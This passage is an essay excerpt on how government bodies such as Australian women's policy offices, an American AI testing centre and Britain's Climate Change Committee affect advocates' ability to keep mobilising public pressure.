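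Reassurance can eventually endanger the official body too. Australian governments set up offices for women's policy earlier than most. *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, from a research project at the Australian National University, concludes that such arrangements could not survive once the movement outside government was no longer visible. A government can then close an office without much protest.

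None of this is a good reason to refuse an office, because without one, interest would usually fade a little later anyway. Still, *Changing Political Opportunity*, Gornick and Meyer's study of the American movement against rape, argues that advocates should judge a success partly by how it affects their chances of mobilising people again. The American AI centre does badly by this standard, because officials can cite it as proof that the government tests AI, while the public no longer sees the results. Britain's Climate Change Committee does much better, since it has to report every year and has repeatedly told Parliament that the government's policies fall short. Before supporting a new body, advocates should find out whether it could publish bad news without a minister's consent. They should also keep enough people outside government to notice if it stops publishing.
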